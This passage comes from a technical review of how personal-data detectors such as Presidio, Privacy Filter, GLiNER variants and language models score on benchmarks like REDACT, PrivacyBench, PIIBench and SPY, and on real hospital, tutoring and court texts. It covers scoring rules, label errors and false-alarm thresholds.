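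AWS then tested four of the models on types of personal data that its basic prompt left out, such as job titles and vehicle identifiers. Their F1 scores were between 0.094 and 0.173. After AWS added definitions and a few examples to the prompt, the scores rose to between 0.725 and 0.805. The low scores therefore reflected the prompt rather than the models' ability to find these items.

Presidio's users cannot close this gap as easily. They can add a list of illnesses, but "she stopped taking insulin last spring" reveals a medical condition without naming one. REDACT therefore shows a weakness in Presidio that matters to anyone who needs to hide such facts, though it doesn't show that Presidio misses 93% of card numbers or email addresses.

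Some of the items in REDACT don't need masking, such as the placeholders "[NAME]" and "REDACTED" or the hypothetical statement "if your accrual were 1.25 sick days per month". A filter that leaves a placeholder alone exposes nobody, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. The benchmark's obfuscated items include these placeholders along with text containing scanning errors, such as a zero in place of the letter O, which can still identify a person. Presidio's 7% recall on obfuscated items therefore mixes harmless misses with harmful ones.

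A full name counts as three items, so "Dana Whitlock" would be one full name, one given name and one family name. A detector that marks the whole name once, as a full name, matches only one of the three, even though masking that name would hide them all.

The language models' lead may also be partly due to how the generated text is written. Vats and colleagues point out that it often states sensitive facts in distinctive words, as in "Religion: Catholic", which makes them easier to find. The tiers are less certain than the other labels. Annotators agreed on them 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

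### PrivacyBench: fewer types and newer models

PrivacyBench, from the data company Tonic.ai, covers far fewer types of personal data than REDACT. Its first version used emails and Slack messages and counted given names, family names, email addresses, usernames and organizations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.906 and Presidio 0.881, compared with 0.636 and 0.195 respectively on REDACT. Both benchmarks' figures use overlap scoring. The gap between the two detectors almost disappears on a test limited to common types, and Presidio had the higher recall, 89.0% against 85.0%.

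The current version, 2.5, has ten types and includes newer models. Its text consists of 18,040 messages and 357 documents from the workspaces of 21 fictional people. For six of these workspaces, annotators labelled all 25,855 items in the messages, PDFs and Word documents. The table gives Ferrara's results against these labels.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic's full pipeline | 90.9% | 94.3% | 0.925 |
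| Tonic's detector alone | 91.3% | 92.9% | 0.921 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.1% | 84.9% | 0.883 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 82.4% | 0.870 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 85.0% | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2% | 82.3% | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 78.4% | 0.848 |
| Presidio | 79.0% | 87.1% | 0.828 |
| GLiNER2 | 83.7% | 68.0% | 0.751 |

Presidio found more of the personal data than any of the language models working alone, the reverse of the REDACT result. It also had the lowest precision. About 21 of every 100 marks were wrong, compared with eight for Claude Opus 5, so Presidio would damage more harmless texts.

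Some of the language models' misses in version 2.5 may reflect failures to extract text rather than failures to recognise personal data. Each model had to write its own program to extract text from the files, including encoded email attachments. But in the first version, the models received plain text, and Presidio still had higher recall than all three Claude models.

Tonic's own products rank first, but that ranking should be treated with caution because the company runs the test and generated the text with its own software. Tonic also improved its pipeline between versions 2 and 2.5, while the test data and the competing language models' outputs stayed the same. Tonic has published the data, the answer key and the scoring code, and Ferrara says none of its models trained on the data. The comparison between Presidio and the language models is less exposed to this conflict of interest, although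 Tonic still chose the types and settings.

The human labels also indicate how incomplete a generated key can be. The key in PrivacyBench covers the main characters and their organizations, but not every name in the text. Claude Opus 5 found 95.1% of the items in this key across all 21 workspaces, but only 84.9% of the items humans labeled in six of them. The two figures cover different sets of text, but incidental names probably account for much of the drop.

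### The résumé test

Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 scored values. They report that the three designs with a trained model caught all 900, while the pattern-only design caught 800 and missed only the 100 referees' names.

The patterns' 88.9% recall follows from how the résumés are put together. Each résumé has nine scored values, and the patterns catch all of them except the referee's name. If each had listed a second referee, with a name and phone number, the same patterns would have caught nine of 11 values, or 82%.

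If the prompt had not given the applicant's name, the patterns would also have missed the applicant's first and last names, and would have found six of the nine values (67%). A shop may be able to supply its customer's name in the same way, but it doesn't know in advance who else its chatbot's answers will mention.

The perfect scores come from résumés that vary very little. They all have the same layout, and the generator used only ten first names, ten last names and five referees' names, so the 100 referees share five names. If the chance of finding each name is independent, a tagger that misses one name in five will still find all five referees' names about a third of the time.

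None of the designs masked any of the 600 business terms that were supposed to stay, such as skills and employers. But the researchers had already added the exclusion list that protects terms such as "pallet jack", so this result is only weak evidence about false alarms on text the researchers had not seen. Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some personal data in messy real text.

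### PIIBench

Jha (2026), in *PIIBench*, merged ten existing corpora into a set of 2,369,883 texts with 48 entity types. The sources include synthetic records as well as Wikipedia, news and company filings. Jha ran eight detectors on a sample of 1,398 texts with exact-match scoring, and Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.1385.

Jha concludes that each detector works only in the domain it was built for. The test itself also lowers the scores, though it is not obvious which part of it lowers them most. Of the 3,383 items in the sample, 873 are accounting terms such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. Leaving them out would raise Presidio's F1 only to about 0.16, because Presidio also missed most of the other items.

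Some of the individual results are hard to believe. Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers and scored only 0.13 on email addresses, although these are about as regular in form as any personal data. Jha's results table lists lack of coverage as the reason for Presidio's scores of zero on IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but Microsoft lists recognizers for both.

In a follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026), Jha reports that the original version had misread the labels from one of the ten sources. After the correction, Presidio scored 0.142 on a new sample of 5,000 texts and the best of the eight detectors scored 0.172, so the misread labels do not explain the low scores either.

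Category names may matter more. The corrected version has 82 types, including both "phone" and "phone number" and three different labels for card numbers, because the source corpora use different terms. Exact scoring requires the right label, and an outside detector cannot determine which term each corpus uses.

Jha also trained a tagger on 799,948 texts from the same ten sources, and it scored 0.648. Such a model can learn that a number is labeled "phone" in one style of text and "phone number" in another. Some of the increase from 0.172 to 0.648 probably comes from learning these conventions, which would not help the tagger find personal data in texts from other sources.

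### Results by type and in live traffic

To compare detectors across different kinds of synthetic text, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran them on the same corpora with no extra training. These are the F1 scores on English text:

| Corpus | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, general | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.855 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron, general | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.559 | 0.478 |
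| Kiji, customer support | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.596 | 0.420 |
| Gretel, finance | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter scores highest on three corpora, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores highest on the other three. Presidio scores lowest on five, but it beats both GLiNER and GPT-4o on customer support messages. Privacy Filter's training may have helped it on some of the corpora. De Bourcy and colleagues say that it was trained on public data and on synthetic text that OpenAI generated. Such synthetic text may resemble the test corpora.

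The benchmarks also follow different labeling rules. SPY labels only the details of the person who wrote the text, as Hsu and Berlin point out, so correctly flagging someone else's phone number counts as a false positive. This probably contributes to Privacy Filter's precision of 32% on the medical texts, where its recall is 82%. Hsu and Berlin also dispute the AI4Privacy labels, and rejected more than half of the positives in five categories.

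Within a corpus, formatted identifiers are usually easier to find than names and addresses. On the customer support messages, Privacy Filter scored 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers, but only 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. Jha's tagger scored 0.952 for social security numbers, but 0.546 for items labelled "name" and 0.618 for items labelled "address". AWS found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored above 0.95 for social security, financial and ID numbers on one corpus, but only about 0.50 for dates, whose boundaries are often ambiguous.

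One exception is Privacy Filter, which did better on names (0.795) than on email addresses (0.659) or phone numbers (0.589) in the financial texts. The types of personal data a detector finds best in one kind of text are therefore a reasonable first guess for another kind, but a developer still needs to check.

Error rates carry over much less well. Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 49% on the financial texts to 85% on AI4Privacy, and these results do not show which figure would apply to a chatbot's answers. Vats and colleagues did not measure how well detector rankings on REDACT match those on real text, because the public corpora of real text cover too few languages and types.

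False alarms are even harder to predict, because these tests contain too little text without personal data to give a useful false positive rate for answers that contain none. REDACT's quality rules allow at most 0.5% of records to have no items of personal data, and every résumé in the ManpowerGroup test has at least nine.

Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" from Privacy Filter outside finance. This figure appears to be the share of the filter's detections that were wrong. That share could be much higher for chatbot answers that mostly contain no personal data.

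## Audits of the benchmarks: disputed labels and alarm thresholds

De Bourcy and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's tagger Privacy Filter, report a token-level F1 for it of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.545 on SPY. Both test sets are synthetic. PII-Masking-300k is a general collection in six languages from AI4Privacy, and SPY consists of medical consultations and legal questions. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) ran the same model on 100 synthetic forms that come with it, such as payslips and bank statements, and got 0.587.

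Two makers of rival detectors have also tested Privacy Filter. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) used 200 texts from SPY. They left out PII-Masking-300k because several public detectors had been trained on part of it, although de Bourcy and colleagues say Privacy Filter had not. The data security company Protegrity used both datasets.

| Test set | Tested by | Scoring rule | F1 |
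|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | Token | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k | Uppala | Exact span | 0.855 |
| PII-Masking-300k | Protegrity | Exact span | 0.59 |
| SPY | de Bourcy and colleagues | Token | 0.545 |
| SPY | Uppala | Exact span | 0.464 medical, 0.453 legal |
| SPY | Zaratiana and colleagues | Exact span | 0.386 medical, 0.360 legal |
| SPY | Protegrity | Exact span | 0.13 |

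### Why the scores differ so much

Blank spaces cause part of the spread in scores. Privacy Filter often includes the space before a name in its span, so the span fails Protegrity's exact scoring. When Protegrity accepted any overlap, F1 on PII-Masking-300k rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Sadani and Kumar found the same stray spaces. Masking an extra space exposes nobody, so the higher figure better reflects how well the model works as a filter. Uppala may have reached 0.855 under an exact rule by removing the spaces before scoring.

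Spaces explain less of the problem on SPY, where Protegrity's overlap score is still only 0.44. The larger problem is that SPY labels only the writer's own details, so when a patient is writing, it labels her phone number but not her sister's. SPY also contains unusual account numbers, which de Bourcy and colleagues blame for some of the misses. In their test, Privacy Filter's precision was 41% and its recall was 80%. In the test by Zaratiana and colleagues, all five detectors had a precision of about 52% or less, as one would expect if marking other people's data counts as an error.

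Privacy Filter can learn SPY's rule from a few examples. Its F1 was 0.879 after training on 1% of SPY's training data, which is at most about 100 texts, and 0.962 after training on 10%. The first 1% raised precision from 41% to 89%. The model probably learned mainly whose numbers to ignore, since so few texts could hardly teach it what a phone number looks like. An output filter trained this way might let the sister's number through, so it could protect fewer people despite its higher score.

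Other models may not learn the rule so quickly. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa on 3,592 of SPY's medical texts, and its F1 reached only 0.477, even though the scoring accepted overlapping spans for this model. That training made three passes through the texts, whereas Privacy Filter's best result with 10% of the data came on the 39th pass.

The errors on the forms look more like real mistakes. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and addresses outside English were the largest group of misses. Invoices and payslips contain many dates that identify nobody, which Privacy Filter's definition excludes. Sadani and Kumar report a precision of 61.9% and a recall of 62.7%, which would give an F1 of 0.623, so their reported F1 of 0.587 is probably an average over documents. They also masked 100 more forms from the same generator, and 24.9% of the listed values remained in full.

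### OpenAI's correction of the labels

De Bourcy and colleagues found that many of Privacy Filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k were labeling mistakes in the dataset. They first ran a rule-based program that removed labels from placeholders such as "Unknown" and settled clear cases where the same string had two types. The score of 0.960 was calculated after this clean-up.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, then reviewed each span that Privacy Filter had marked but that had no label in the dataset. It classified about 10,000 of these spans as missing a label. They occur in about 8,000 of the 47,728 test texts, or about one in six. Human reviewers checked 100 of the 10,000 and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

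Once the developers stopped counting these spans as false alarms, precision rose from 94.0% to 96.8% and F1 from 0.960 to 0.974. If the 100 checked spans were a random sample, GPT-5.4 was probably wrong about no more than 3% of the 10,000, so most of the gain is sound. The same procedure barely changed the score on CredData, a set of code files containing passwords and keys, where F1 rose from 0.842 to 0.844.

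However, the correction doesn't cover items that the dataset labels as personal data and Privacy Filter missed. The developers had a model review these too, but it agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so they left the labels unchanged. Some of these labels are presumably wrong too, and removing the wrong ones would have raised Privacy Filter's score further.

More seriously, nobody looked for mistakes that Privacy Filter and the dataset share. If both overlook a name, it isn't counted as a miss or as a missing label, so recall looks higher than it is. There could be many such names, since at least one text in six is missing a label.

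The corrected score is also a poor basis for ranking detectors, because GPT-5.4 reviewed only Privacy Filter's marks. If another detector finds a real name that both Privacy Filter and the dataset missed, the name still counts as a false alarm. OpenAI nonetheless describes Privacy Filter as state of the art on PII-Masking-300k after correction. Supporting that claim would require reviewing every competitor's marks in the same way.

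### Relabelling by written definitions

Hsu and Berlin, of Cisco, relabelled whole datasets without using any detector's output. Jha's PIIBench had already given ten datasets a common list of type names, but it kept each dataset's decisions about which strings to label. Hsu and Berlin replaced those decisions as well.

They wrote definitions for 12 categories: email addresses, IP addresses, bank routing codes, and phone, card, bank account, passport, driver's licence, medical licence, patient, social security and tax numbers. Each definition covers what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must contain, where the span starts and ends, and how to treat borderline cases. An email address usually needs no supporting context because its form is distinctive. A row of digits counts as a bank account number only if the text contains some sign that it is one, such as a mention of banking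 or payments.

GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, applied the definitions to 77 public datasets with about 1.12 million examples. The datasets include chatbot conversations, prompts that attack chatbots, and collections made for personal data detection. Hsu and Berlin trained a tagger with 141 million parameters on this data. A version with 307 million parameters raised average recall by less than one percentage point.

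The tagger first predicts which categories of personal data occur anywhere in the text. It also scores each token, and the program keeps a marked span only if the tagger has found that span's category in the text. This removes many strings that only look like personal data. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, a detector for conversations, also scores the text as a whole, but it returns this score separately, as a measure of how sensitive the conversation is.

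For testing, Hsu and Berlin relabelled parts of two synthetic datasets that they had kept out of training: a different AI4Privacy release, with about 500,000 texts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron. The AI4Privacy labels changed most for card, driver's licence, passport, social security and tax numbers. For each of these five categories, of the texts marked as containing it in either the original or the new labels, between 59% and 86% were marked only in the original. For example, AI4Privacy labels a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", but nothing in the sentence indicates a passport.

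Hsu and Berlin then searched the texts for words that name the category, such as "passport" or "SSN". These words appear in 54.2% of the texts labeled positive both times, but in only 0.24% of those rejected in the relabeling. With looser clues such as "ID" or "payment", the figures are 80.4% and 27.5%. The gap confirms that GPT-5 Mini followed definitions that require evidence in the text, but it doesn't show whether a detector should require such evidence.

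Which label is right depends on the filter's purpose. The original label probably records that whoever generated the sentence put a passport number in it, while the new label records whether a reader could tell. If a chatbot outputs someone's real passport number without the word "passport", the number is still exposed, but a test with the new labels would not count the filter's failure to flag it. However, a filter that flags every string of this form would also flag many booking references and product codes.

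The two sets of labels mostly agree on Nemotron. The main difference is in IP addresses, where 29% of the positives appear only under the new labels. Almost all of these are addresses inside web links, which Nemotron labels only as links.

Two newer language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, judged 50 disputed texts from each of the five AI4Privacy categories. They agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases respectively, and in 100% and 98% of the IP address cases. They had to decide whether the context supported the category. The new definitions use the same standard, so the question favoured the new labels.

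Even so, the judges preferred the original AI4Privacy labels about 30% of the time. If the sampled disputes are typical, the relabelling removed roughly a fifth of all positives in these categories that the judges would have kept. Hsu and Berlin read the cases where both judges preferred the original label and found that most were inconclusive or depended on a national format. For example, one text contains 756.0754.6599.08, which has the form of a Swiss social security number, but no word in the text identifies it as one.

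### Setting every detector to the same alarm limit

A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate, because lowering the threshold raises both. Hsu and Berlin therefore compared detectors on real conversations at a fixed false positive rate. They cite *PII-TRACE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn chatbot conversations, for the finding that detectors with good benchmark results can still flag a lot of ordinary traffic.

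Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini labels 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, using the 12 definitions.
2. Each detector gives every conversation a score for each category it covers.
3. For each detector and category, the researchers choose the lowest threshold that wrongly flags at most 0.1% of conversations, or about 100.
4. They apply that threshold to the AI4Privacy and Nemotron texts and count how many of the texts containing the category the detector flags.

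The table gives the resulting recall in percent, first under the new labels and then under the original ones. A dash means the detector has no category close enough to compare. Zaratiana and colleagues developed the Fastino GLiNER2 model.

| Category | Hsu and Berlin's tagger | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI4Privacy** | | | | |
| Card number | 97.6 / 95.5 | 68.5 / 57.3 | 56.8 / 41.6 | – |
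| Driver's licence | 90.9 / 30.6 | – | 72.3 / 18.5 | – |
| Email address | 99.9 / 100.0 | 98.3 / 98.3 | 98.2 / 98.3 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| Passport | 96.7 / 74.0 | – | 82.5 / 19.7 | – |
| Phone number | 90.4 / 79.7 | 80.8 / 74.3 | 93.5 / 88.6 | 94.8 / 95.3 |
| Social security | 92.3 / 23.7 | 49.4 / 12.6 | – | – |
| Tax number | 85.4 / 39.4 | 63.7 / 24.3 | 39.5 / 11.0 | – |
| **Nemotron** | | | | |
| Bank routing code | 99.9 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 62.8 / 62.3 | – |
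| Card number | 99.7 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 97.5 / 97.4 | – |
| Email address | 99.8 / 99.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.6 / 98.6 |
| IP address | 98.6 / 99.9 | 72.1 / 99.5 | 65.2 / 92.2 | – |
| Phone number | 99.5 / 99.6 | 98.9 / 99.1 | 91.5 / 91.6 | 86.6 / 86.8 |
| Social security | 99.1 / 99.4 | 97.9 / 98.9 | – | – |
| Tax number | 96.9 / 99.0 | 92.9 / 99.9 | 84.7 / 87.5 | – |

Hsu and Berlin's tagger has the highest recall in 11 of the 14 rows under the new labels and in 9 under the original ones. NVIDIA GLiNER has the highest recall for card and tax numbers on Nemotron.

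The choice of labels changes the size of the gaps between detectors more than their ranking. The same tagger output has a recall of 92.3% or 23.7% for social security numbers on AI4Privacy, depending on which labels are used. On IP addresses, the tagger leads NVIDIA GLiNER by 26.5 percentage points under the new labels and by 0.4 under Nemotron's own. NVIDIA GLiNER was trained on Nemotron's training texts and probably learned from them to leave IP addresses inside links unmarked. Each detector benefits from labels like those it was trained on.

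The tagger still leads where the labels are not in dispute. It found all the English AI4Privacy texts labelled in both sets as containing a card, social security or tax number, while NVIDIA GLiNER found 65.5% of them. This is better evidence for the tagger than the number of rows it wins.

The comparison favours the tagger in another way, though. Its training labels and the judgements of what counted as a false alarm on WildChat both came from GPT-5 Mini and the same 12 definitions. A detector that follows a different definition raises more false alarms on WildChat, so it needs a higher threshold and loses recall, even when the test uses the original labels.

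Hsu and Berlin checked this by counting every flag on WildChat as a false alarm, regardless of GPT-5 Mini's label. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the tagger led in 12 rows under the new labels and nine under the original ones, compared with 14 and ten when they used GPT-5 Mini's labels to identify false alarms, so its lead depends only slightly on those labels. The check does not work at 0.1%, because real phone numbers alone appear in 0.41% of the conversations. Several competing detectors also gave the maximum score to more conversations than that limit allows, so no threshold could bring them within it.

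### What the recall figures mean for a filter

An item counts as found in the table only if the detector assigns it the right category. When the competing detectors missed an item that the tagger found, they had usually given it the wrong category. In one German text, NVIDIA GLiNER labelled a card number as a tax number and Fastino GLiNER2 labelled it as a phone number. A filter that masks every category would still have hidden the number, so a filter using Fastino GLiNER2 would leak fewer card numbers than the detector's 57% recall suggests.

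Privacy Filter's recall for phone numbers on Nemotron is also hard to interpret. The filter is designed to mark only private people's numbers, but the new definitions also include organizations' numbers, so some of the 13% it missed may be numbers it was meant to ignore.

Detectors find the right text more easily than they mark its exact characters. Hsu and Berlin measured exact-span F1 separately, using the new labels and, for each detector, the threshold that worked best on a sample of the test data. On AI4Privacy, their tagger scored 0.816 and Fastino GLiNER2 scored 0.851 on the six categories both detectors cover. The tagger scored higher in the other five comparisons, including 0.895 to Privacy Filter's 0.840 on email addresses and phone numbers.

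The alarm limit also affects how the detectors compare. When Hsu and Berlin raised it from 0.1% to 0.5%, Fastino GLiNER2's recall for AI4Privacy card numbers rose from 57% to 82% under the new labels, but NVIDIA GLiNER's rose only from 69% to 71%. For phone numbers, Privacy Filter led the tagger by 94.8% to 90.4% at the lower limit but trailed it by 96.7% to 99.1% at the higher one. A developer who can tolerate five times as many false alarms might therefore choose a different detector.

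Each false-alarm limit applies to one category, and false alarms add up across all 12. To keep the whole filter's false-alarm rate at 0.1%, a developer would have to limit each category to about 0.008%, or eight conversations in 100,000. One or two chance matches could then shift a threshold noticeably, so setting it reliably would take a much larger sample. Recall would also fall below the figures in the table, probably most for detectors such as Fastino GLiNER2 that already miss many more items when the limit drops from 0.5% to 0.1%.

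WildChat conversations include users' messages, and the recall figures come from synthetic text. Hsu and Berlin warn that other traffic may need new thresholds. For an output filter, a developer would have to set the thresholds using the model's own answers, and would still need labelled examples of real personal data in those answers to measure recall.

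## Tests on real text labelled by people

Testing a detector on real personal data exposes that data to whoever labels it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* warns against outsourcing the labelling for this reason. Measuring recall also takes far more reading than measuring precision, because annotators must also read the text the detector did not flag. Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in 0.41% of chatbot conversations. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 24,000 conversations to find 100 that contain one.

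The finished test sets are also hard to share. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, compared six detectors on four collections of US hospital notes. One of the four is no longer available because of privacy concerns. Another is their own, which they cannot release because it still contains patients' real details.

Many researchers therefore replace the real details with invented ones of the same kind, called surrogates. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) gave new names to the people in 1,381 Stanford hospital notes, moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, and encrypted ID numbers while keeping their length and structure. The rest of each note is real.

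### Web text

*Personal Information Parroting* measures only precision. It compares R&R, a new set of regular expressions and rules, with WIMBD, an older set of patterns, on the Pile. The researchers checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each detector and type of data. R&R covers four types, so about 1,000 of the detections were its own, and 483 of those were real. (The researchers later used these 483 items to test memorization.) The researchers also estimated how many of R&R's matches in the whole Pile were real:

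| Type | Matches | Estimated real items | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The paper's text gives an average precision of 0.3 for phone numbers. That figure is probably higher because it does not weight the checked samples by how common each source type is in the Pile.

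About a million of the US phone matches are therefore false, even though R&R rejects numbers that break the North American numbering plan or closely follow words such as "ISBN" and "patent". Computer code is one cause. The line `MAXINT=2147483647` sets the largest value that a common type of integer can hold, but 214 is also a Dallas area code, and 214-748-3647 has the form of a valid phone number. R&R's exclusion list contains this number, but no list can cover every ten-digit constant in code. WIMBD has fewer rules for rejecting matches, and its precision on phone numbers was close to zero.

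An earlier study by Subramani and colleagues (2023) also measured only precision. It compared patterns with Presidio on web text and found slightly higher precision for Presidio, but the researchers checked only a few hundred detections.

### Tutoring transcripts

Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) measured both precision and recall in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*. Their test set, MathEd-PII, contains 115,620 messages from 1,000 online mathematics tutoring sessions.

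The conversations are real, but the personal data in them is not. The tutoring platform had already removed whatever its own version of Presidio marked, and the researchers never saw the originals. They had a language model judge each redaction from the surrounding messages, look for personal data that Presidio had missed, and write new text to fill the gaps. Three researchers checked the model's work on 100 sessions and corrected its instructions before it processed all 1,000. The model therefore invented the names in the test and reconstructed many of the numbers that detectors might mistake for personal data.

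According to the model's review, the platform's filter had also removed something harmless from 65% of the 4,648 messages with redactions. In one, it had apparently mistaken the decimals of 1335.8571, the answer to a division, for a driver's licence number. The filter had also missed 159 names. Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and people often skip capitals in a chat.

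Zhou and colleagues then ran Presidio with two different name taggers, and six language models with a basic instruction:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard tagger | 25.4% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Presidio, transformer tagger | 23.0% | 78.1% | 0.355 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 57.8% | 0.646 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 62.0% | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.9% | 70.7% | 0.732 |
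| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.8% | 77.1% | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.1% | 73.0% | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 76.0% | 0.818 |

As on PrivacyBench, Presidio found about as much personal data as the best language models but raised many more false alarms. Its recall may be a little overstated, because the labels started from Presidio's own redactions.

Most of Presidio's false alarms come from its date recognizer, which produced 3,386 of about 4,360 with the standard tagger. A fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date, and the transcripts contain only three real dates. Another 344 false alarms were strings wrongly marked as driver's licences. Turning off these two recognizers would have raised precision from 25% to about 70% and lost at most three correct detections. The better language models would still lead, but by much less.

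Telling the language models about the mathematics helped little. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.821 when the instruction identified which messages were mathematical, and fell to 0.796 with a general warning that numbers might be part of a mathematics problem.

Errors on names are harder to fix with settings. In "If Alex has 5 apples", Alex is a character in a word problem, so marking the name as personal data is a false alarm. Presidio raised 330 false alarms on names and Gemini 3 Pro raised 63, although, judging by the counts, both found about 80% of the real names. In the mathematical passages, Gemini found 62% of all personal data and Presidio found 72%. Gemini may have mistaken some real students for characters in problems, but the published results do not break down these misses.

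### Court rulings

Pilán and colleagues (2022) labelled rulings of the European Court of Human Rights for *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*. Rulings pose less of a privacy problem because the court has already published them. The labels separate direct identifiers, such as full names and case numbers, from quasi-identifiers, such as dates and places. A detector gets credit for an item only if it masks every mention of it.

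A 2021 version of Presidio found 46% of the direct identifiers. It missed every case number because it did not cover that type, and a case number is enough to look up the applicant. A general tagger for names, places, dates and numbers found 94%, but only because it marked case numbers as ordinary numbers. The tagger's precision was 44%, since rulings mention many people, places and laws that do not identify the applicant.

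Pilán and colleagues also trained a tagger on rulings from the same collection. It found all the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers, with a precision of 84%. These figures cover only the applicant, the one person the labels are meant to protect. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) reuses 144 of the rulings, chosen because they describe at least two people, and tests what a reader can infer about each person.

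### Hospital notes

Most labelled real text comes from hospitals. US privacy rules allow them to share notes for research once they have removed 18 types of identifier, so they have long needed detectors. For years the standard test was the i2b2/UTHealth collection of 1,304 records, in which made-up details replace the real identifiers. It comes from a 2014 competition described in *Automated systems for the de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Stubbs, Kotfila and Uzuner, 2015). *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* counts 28,867 labelled items in the collection, of which 43% are dates and only five are email addresses. Results on it are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would find the contact details that a chatbot might reveal.

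Heider and Meystre used this collection and three others. Average recall on names ranged from 48.8% for deid, a rule-based tool, to 95.9% for CliniDeID. Deid often marked only part of a name.

Two recent studies tested detectors on medical records containing patients' real details. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 records from a British hospital group, mainly X-ray and tissue reports, each labelled by two clinicians. The studies use different scoring methods, so the table compares detectors only within each study.

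| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas notes (Palacios and colleagues)** | | |
| Regular expressions | 96.4% | 57.4% |
| Regular expressions and spaCy's tagger | 34.4% | 77.3% |
| OpenMed PII, a trained tagger | 69.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| **British records (Kuo and colleagues)** | | |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| AnonCAT, a tagger tuned on local records | 97.8% | 85.0% |
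| GPT-4 with ten examples | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with five examples | 7.7% | 99.0% |

In the Texas notes, adding a general name tagger to the patterns raised the share of personal data found by 20 percentage points but caused 7,832 false alarms, because the tagger mistook medicines, diagnoses and body parts for names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on both measures. Its advantage was greatest for items that are hard to recognise by their form, such as pager codes and internal extensions. Llama's 99% recall is of little use, because about 12 of every 13 words it removed were harmless.

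In the British results, detector accuracy depended heavily on local writing habits. Before tuning, AnonCAT found only 24% of phone numbers, because the hospitals use short internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on 365 local records, it found 99%, but its recall on names fell from 98% to 79%. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on free-text reports of bone and joint X-rays. Only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients, so the high recall on names applies mainly to doctors and other staff.

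Trained taggers also do worse on notes from other hospitals. Posada and colleagues trained a tagger on Stanford notes that a language model had labelled. The tagger found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but only 39% in the i2b2 collection. Some items are hard even for large language models, and none of the four they tested found more than 66% of locations.

### What the annotators missed

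Human labels are also incomplete. When the British clinicians disagreed, it was always because one had overlooked something. In the Texas notes, language models marked 414 items that the annotators had not labelled, many of them local abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all identifying.

Palacios and colleagues then added 227 missing labels to the ten notes where the models and annotators differed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%, because it had left most of the newly labelled items in place when given its standard instruction. A detector can therefore have high recall simply because it overlooks the same things as the annotators. Naming the missing categories in the instruction recovered 48 of 61 such misses across the full set, but the researchers wrote that instruction after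 studying errors in the same notes.

### The same detectors on real and synthetic text

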